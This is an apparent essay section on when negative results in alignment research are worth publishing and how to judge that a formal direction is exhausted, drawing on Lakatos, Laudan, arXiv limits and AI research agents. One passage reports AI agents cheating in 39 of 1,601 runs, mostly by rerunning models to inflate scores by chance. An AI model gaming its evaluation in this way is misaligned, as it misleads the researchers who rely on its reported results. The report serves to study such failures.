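There is little direct evidence about how alignment researchers see these incentives. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* considers a registry that would guarantee publication whatever the results. Its author expects that writing up negative results may not be worth the effort for researchers, especially if their colleagues don't think highly of the venue. Reviewing the reports might also be a bad use of the best reviewers' time. But without review, the registry could fill with failures from which readers learn almost nothing, since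 a technique may have failed only because somebody applied it badly.

The post also says that sharing might make research less varied, because researchers who read about each other's work may all drift towards the same ideas. Sharing could instead make research more varied, because they may avoid all starting with the same bad idea. Overall, the author thinks the registry isn't a very good idea and suggests cheaper measures. Respected researchers could speak up for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

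The grants make sense because a funder can add 20 hours of writing to a 300-hour project for about 7% more. If the funder also supports other people working on related problems, it benefits when one of them avoids repeating the project. A researcher whose contract is about to end has no such reason to spend a week describing what went wrong.

Authors sometimes benefit directly from publishing, as Gowers did when Pudlák's email saved him from further work on a doomed approach. They get this benefit only if they publish while they still care about the answer. After they have moved on, the reward is mostly other researchers' respect, which is worth more to someone with an established reputation than to a student who has nothing else to show for the year.

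### Cheap attempts and expensive readers

AI models make attempts and write-ups much cheaper without helping experts read faster. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that an AI agent doing alignment research cost them about $4 an hour, while they paid experienced human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, a 300-hour attempt in the invented example would cost $45,000 for a person and $1,200 for an AI system.

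Suppose the system also writes its own report for almost nothing, and 200 experts each spend 15 minutes reading it, at a total cost of $7,500. If the report only prevents other AI attempts, it has to prevent more than six to be worthwhile. If AI systems read it instead of people, the reading costs $200, and the report pays for itself by preventing a sixth of an attempt. The comparison is crude because an hour of an AI agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Still, it suggests putting records of AI failures where other AI systems can search them, and showing people only a short summary.

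Preprint servers already receive more than their human moderators can read. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics, physics and computer science, limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people used to be able to produce papers only so quickly, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain those who went far beyond that practical limit. AI tools have removed the limit. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

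The server's main category for artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold in those two years, 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology site QbitAI. Moderators were seeing more papers with little content and more "salami papers", which split one piece of research into several papers. A rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit because somebody had to look at it.

Avasthi (2026) objects in a Substack post that, under arXiv's rule, the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people are doing. That description is fair, but if arXiv accepted everything, readers' time would still be scarce, and each reader would have to repeat the moderators' sorting.

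The limit won't affect a theorist who finishes two papers a year, but someone who produces several results a month with AI will have to choose which to submit, and is unlikely to use a submission on a failure. A preprint about one failed definition may also look like the kind of thin paper that moderators complain about. Authors could reasonably combine several related failures in one preprint, which readers would probably prefer. Forum posts don't count towards the limit, which is another reason to report small failures there.

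### What AI researchers do with earlier attempts

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that AI agents do better research when they can see what others have tried. They had teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to train bad habits out of smaller AI models, such as sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a method, tested it in about half an hour of training, and posted the result and the code to a forum that the other four could read.

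The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect one a method closed. When the researchers removed the forum, the score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In another comparison, removing a survey of the published literature reduced the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so luck could explain some of the differences. The forum contained both successes and failures, so any benefit could have come from knowing what failed, copying what worked, or both.

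Ideas from people made less difference. Thirty runs that started from an experienced researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. An untested proposal may be less useful than a tested one, because the agents could think of plausible methods themselves but couldn't know the results without running them.

All of this concerns training methods that a computer can score automatically. An agent that posts a failed definition of corrigibility has no score to attach to it, and another agent may not be able to tell whether the definition or the criticism of it is wrong. Lean could do the scoring for proofs, but only once a proof is finished.

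The agents kept unusually good records. Before testing a method, each agent had to write a short paper describing it and the reasons for trying it, and nobody could change the paper after seeing the result. The agents produced 1,601 methods across all the runs. Reading the papers at 15 minutes each would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Chen and colleagues instead published totals and a summary of the patterns, which take less than an hour to read.

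Those totals make the successes easier to judge. The winning method for a problem was typically the best of about 150, and the scores were noisy, so Chen and colleagues warn that the winner's score is probably too high. Readers who saw only the winning method couldn't have corrected for this. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those the agent had only rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

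A large count of failed attempts can make a search look more thorough than it was. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, which came from a well-known paper. A reader who saw that hundreds of attempts had fallen short might conclude that the problem was nearly hopeless, when the agents had mostly tried variations on one idea. A useful count groups the attempts by approach, as ARC did with the 197 proposals in its contest.

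In mathematics, a count of failures helps other people decide what to try. Suppose a company announces that its AI system has proved ten open conjectures. If it attempted 12, a mathematician with a similar problem should probably try the system. If it attempted 1,000, the mathematician should expect to spend a lot of computing time, and perhaps a lot of reading, for a small chance of success. The company can report the number of attempts in one line, so nobody has to read 990 failed proofs. The people who had privately run AI models on the natural latents conjecture mentioned their failures only after Lorell succeeded, so in July 2026 nobody else could use them to estimate the odds.

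## How researchers judge that a formal direction is exhausted

A formal direction is exhausted when it is no longer worth working on. A count of failed attempts can help researchers decide when to stop as well as what to try, but in theoretical alignment research the decision to stop rarely follows from a proof. Wentworth and Lorell dropped their lemma because of a counterexample, but Matolcsi left ARC with a list of doubts, and MIRI's leaders gave up on two programmes that nobody had refuted. Researchers stop for very different reasons, and a later reader who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether it still applies.

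### Four grounds for stopping

A theorem that rules a direction out is the most decisive reason to stop. Researchers need a correct proof and an argument that the theorem covers what they wanted to do. The barrier results about P versus NP, for example, cover only certain methods of proof, and an impossibility theorem about agents with unlimited memory may not apply to any machine that people could build. A write-up should therefore state exactly which methods or definitions the theorem excludes and which of its assumptions would be easiest to drop.

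Researchers may also find that their requirements conflict. Suppose an AI assistant must always obey its user's latest instruction and must never destroy anything the user will want later. It can't do both if an angry user tells it to delete photographs they will want back the next day. One such case shows that no definition meets every requirement, but other researchers can still drop or weaken one. The author should therefore report the smallest set of requirements that conflict. If only two out of five do, dropping one of the other three won't resolve the conflict.

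Sometimes each repair to a formalization fixes the latest counterexample and explains nothing else. This pattern is visible only across the whole series, because any single repair may look reasonable. A write-up should therefore list the repairs in order, with the case that prompted each and any other cases it turned out to handle.

Finally, a direction may work, but too late or only with more money than is available. This judgment depends on forecasts of how much work remains and how much time or money there is, so two people can agree about all the mathematics and still disagree about whether to stop. The author should give the date, the deadline they had in mind, the steps that remained, and what would make the work worth resuming. The date matters because these forecasts, unlike theorems, can become outdated.

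### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The best-known method for judging a series of repairs comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) judges whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they are willing to change. Newton's hard core was his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and looked for another planet pulling on it, which is how they found Neptune.

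Nearly every research programme has counterexamples, so having some doesn't make a programme bad. Lakatos points out that when Newton published his theory, it couldn't properly explain the Moon's motion. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict things that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new or their new predictions keep failing.

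Definitions can also degenerate through repairs that Lakatos would call ad hoc. Suppose a definition of optimization wrongly includes Filan's bottle cap. Adding "except bottle caps" fixes that case but has no consequences for any other object. A broader rule might give the right answer in every case anyone has tried and still have no connection with the idea behind the definition.

New predictions are harder to identify for a definition, because researchers usually know the test cases in advance. Physicists have had the same difficulty. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, so Einstein's explanation didn't predict anything unknown. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's proposal to count a known fact as new if the theory wasn't designed to explain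 it. By that standard, a definition designed to exclude the bottle cap gets no credit for excluding it, but it gets some credit for handling the Go player correctly if its author had never thought of that case. Authors should therefore say which cases they had in mind when they wrote a definition.

Lakatos seems to have applied the idea to philosophy before he applied it to science. He criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of evidence. Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. That question led to sub-problems, which led to further sub-problems, and he solved enough of them for the programme to appear active. By the end, it was producing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos objected when researchers solved only problems they had created themselves, but he didn't mind them changing their problem as long as the new one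 was more interesting.

Agent foundations makes few predictions about anything observable, so the more useful test is probably whether the latest lemma would matter to somebody who had never heard of the programme. If it matters only because an earlier lemma needs it, and the same was true of the previous three, the programme may be exhausted.

### Programmes that recover

The usual objection to Lakatos is that a degenerating programme can recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating, compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same populations, which heredity couldn't explain, and the environmental programme became the stronger of the two.

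The philosopher Paul Feyerabend turned this objection into a dilemma. Either Lakatos's standards require scientists to abandon degenerating programmes, including some that would have recovered, or they require nothing and have no practical use.

Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not telling scientists which ones to pursue. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but mustn't deny its poor record. He wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He wanted the scores of rival programmes to be public at all times. He also thought that journal editors should reject most papers from a degenerating programme and that funders should refuse to support it.

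The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Feyerabend's dilemma still open. Cutting off a programme's money does look a lot like telling people to stop. But the case for a public record still holds, because the possibility that a programme will recover is a reason to keep good records. Lakatos's advice to editors could get in the way, since nobody can see a failing programme's record if editors reject everything from it. But he was thinking of papers that restate the programme's position or explain away the evidence against it, so an editor could follow his advice and still publish an honest account of what went wrong.

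Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, wrote *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), which is among the works that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress*, turned philosophers' attention from finished theories to how science changes. Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as the best account available, from pursuing it, which means working on it to see where it leads. Suppose an old approach has solved 40 problems, but only one in the past five years, while a new one has solved six, four of them last year. A researcher could reasonably accept the old approach while pursuing the new one.

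Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue an approach if it is progressing faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990) criticizes this rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with particular attention to cognitive science. The rule would be hard to apply in agent foundations, where people disagree about which problems have been solved, and a new idea has no rate of progress to measure.

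The distinction between accepting a plan and pursuing it is still useful without the rule. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. That is no reason to accept that its plan will work, but it may be a good enough reason to pursue it. A researcher who ends a write-up with "I no longer believe this will work" should also say whether they think anyone else should continue.

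### What five failures prove

Researchers often give up on a problem because several capable people have already tried it and failed. How much their failure proves depends on figures nobody knows exactly, but an invented example shows how the reasoning works.

Suppose you think there is a 60% chance that a proof is within reach, meaning that each serious attempt has a 20% chance of finding it. If it isn't within reach, every attempt will fail. After n independent failures, the chance that a proof is within reach is

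0.6 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.4).

With five failures, 0.8⁵ is about 0.328, so the result is 0.197/0.597, or about 33%.

| Independent failures | Chance that a proof is within reach | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 49% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 14% | 2.8% |

Five failures therefore fall far short of proving that the approach can't work, though they may still be a good reason to stop. In the earlier example, an attempt takes 300 hours and a proof would be worth 3,000, so an attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 10% chance of success. By that rule, researchers should stop after two failures, when there is still about an even chance that the approach can produce a proof. They could then accurately report that another attempt wasn't worth the time, but not that the approach can't work.

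The five attempts may also have been similar. If five people learned the same techniques from the same supervisor, their failures might amount to only two independent ones, which would leave the chance at about 49% instead of 33%. If all five made exactly the same attempt, the chance would be 55%. Readers can correct for this only if the reports describe the methods.

The effort behind each attempt also matters. If each person spent only an afternoon on the problem and had a 5% chance of finding a proof that was within reach, five failures would still leave a 54% chance that one is within reach. Many of the Erdős problems that Tao discussed may be in this situation.

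Hidden failures have the opposite effect. If ten people tried independently and failed, but only five reported it, someone who knew about all ten attempts would put the chance at 14%. A reader who has seen only the five reports would put it at 33% and might spend a year on the problem.

Past failures are a weaker reason to abandon a direction once better tools exist. Suppose an AI system finds a proof 60% of the time when one is within reach. After five human failures, its first attempt has about a 20% chance of success, which is higher than the first person's 12%. If the system also fails, that is about as much evidence that no proof is within reach as four human failures, because the system misses a reachable proof 40% of the time and 0.8⁴ is roughly 0.4.

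### Soares's review of natural abstractions

An expert who has closely studied another researcher's approach can offer better evidence about whether it is exhausted than a count of attempts. In 2023 Soares published *A rough and incomplete review* of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the research that led to natural latents. Both men hoped to find concepts that any capable mind would have to use. Soares gave the example of a box of gas. Even an extremely intelligent AI can do little better than use the average energy to predict one particle's speed far in the future, unless it can simulate the whole box. Perhaps "tree" and "window" are concepts of the same general kind.

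Soares had tried without success to develop this idea at MIRI by a different route. He doesn't describe that attempt in the review, so readers can't tell whether it had anything in common with Wentworth's. His criticism of Wentworth is much more specific.

In one criticism, Soares disputed Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. For example, a market of two people is offered a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The next deal gives Alice $3 and costs Bob $1, so Bob refuses. Together the two deals would have made each of them $2 richer. Soares argued that capable traders would accept both and settle up between themselves. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, but only after Soares reduced the claim to this example, because earlier attempts to make the point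 in general terms hadn't convinced him.

Wentworth's telephone theorem had a more serious problem. It concerns what information survives over long distances, but Soares found that it applied only to infinitely many variables and objected, "There are only finitely many windows!" Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each person accidentally reverses it once in a billion times. After infinitely many people, nothing is left of the message, but after a million, it is still 99.9% likely to be right. A theorem about the infinite line is true but doesn't show how well the message survives along a finite one.

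Soares also questioned a theorem about short summaries of data. In a survey of people's heights, for example, the mean and variance may contain everything the data can tell you about the underlying distribution. The theorem describes the mathematical form that distributions take when such a summary exists. Soares thought it assumed the existence of these summaries, when the real question was why they exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he hadn't paid it enough attention.

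Soares concluded that Wentworth had oversold his results, but not that the direction was exhausted. He thought somebody could plausibly repair the telephone theorem, and he was enthusiastic about the research overall. In Laudan's terms, he argued against accepting the results but supported pursuing the research further.

In the comments, Wentworth conceded that he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite cases. He added that their conversations took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, but he doubted that this fully explained the disagreement. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, didn't feel misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as not yet robust. Soares had heard similar caveats but still thought the results were oversold.

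By the end of the year, Wentworth and Lorell had an answer to the objection about finite cases. An earlier forum post, *Natural Latents*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each flip the same biased coin 1,000 times and note whether heads or tails came up more often. They nearly always get the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. The post's main theorem then guarantees that, once you know the coin's bias, the flips add at most about 0.12 bits of information about Alice's answer. The 2025 paper of the same name also has theorems that allow for small errors.

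The question about summaries is still open in a new form. One reader called the earlier post a classic and noted that nobody seems to know which properties of a world or an agent make natural latents common. Another found the idea helpful for thinking about everyday questions but hadn't got much value from it so far. A former scientist thought it blindingly obvious that natural latents exist, but was reassured by the proof that they are basically unique.

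By Lakatos's standard, the programme has made theoretical progress since the review. The new framework handles finite cases and has led to results about when two agents can translate each other's concepts. The programme has made much less progress toward its practical goal of recognizing concepts inside real AI systems. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth writes that his plan for alignment hasn't changed much in the past few years and still depends on clearing up basic confusions about agency and abstraction.

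Anyone who abandoned natural abstractions because of Soares's review would have missed the repair, which came within months. The review was still useful because it identified the missing steps. Soares almost didn't publish it. He spent about a year hoping to write something more thorough, then posted what he had because he wasn't getting the better version written.

### The grounds applied to alignment research

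Utility indifference failed mainly because its desiderata conflict, and a later impossibility theorem shows that no reward function in a certain class can satisfy them all. Many of the repairs to the correction term also look degenerating, because they fixed one failure by partly reintroducing another. Researchers can still change the desiderata, and several have.

A counterexample disproved the resampling lemma in its original form, so no better tool will prove it. Work on the conjecture that depended on the lemma had only stalled, as Lorell's Lean proof showed.

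Counterexamples ruled out most proposals in ARC's ELK contest, but only by ARC's very strict standard. Matolcsi's criticism of the wider programme resembles Lakatos's criticism of Carnap, since each answer seemed to create another problem that nobody could state precisely. Lakatos would have wanted bolder claims like those in Christiano's 2026 reply, but ARC has barely tested them.

MIRI's leaders ended their closed project, and changed the institute's mission in 2024, partly because they thought too little time was left. The soundness of both decisions therefore depends partly on the accuracy of their forecasts.

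### When AI succeeds where experts failed

In 2026 AI systems proved some famous conjectures that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. This weakens "experts tried and failed" as evidence, because an expert's failure mostly shows what people can do with the methods and patience they have. For the conjecture that five people failed to prove, the chance that a proof was within human reach was 33%. If AI systems can prove a quarter of the conjectures that are beyond people, the chance that a person or an AI system will prove this one rises to about 50%.

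Nobody knows whether a quarter is the right figure, and checking it would require counting the attempts as well as the successes. The famous conjectures are better evidence than the Erdős problems, because so many experts had tried to solve them.

Of the reasons for stopping, AI progress affects cost the most. A barrier theorem applies to an AI system's proofs as much as to a person's, and conflicting desiderata still can't all be satisfied. In the earlier example, an AI system's attempt cost as much as eight hours of a researcher's time instead of 300. If its attempts were as good as a person's and fully independent, it would be worth continuing until 22 had failed, rather than two. But 22 runs of the same model may be equivalent to far fewer independent attempts, and the progress that makes them cheap may also leave less time for the theory to be useful.

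AI proofs help less when the definition is in doubt. Suppose five researchers have failed to define corrigibility, and an AI system then produces a definition with a Lean proof that it meets every desideratum on their list. Lean can confirm that the definition has those properties, but not that the list is complete. The calculation about five failures doesn't apply here either, because it assumes that everyone would recognize a success.

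AI systems may be more useful for showing that a definition is wrong. A model can search for a counterexample, as Claude Opus 5 did with the stronger version of the natural latents theorem, or prove that two desiderata conflict. People can then check the result. Someone still has to decide whether a counterexample matters, as the dispute over Filan's Go player showed.
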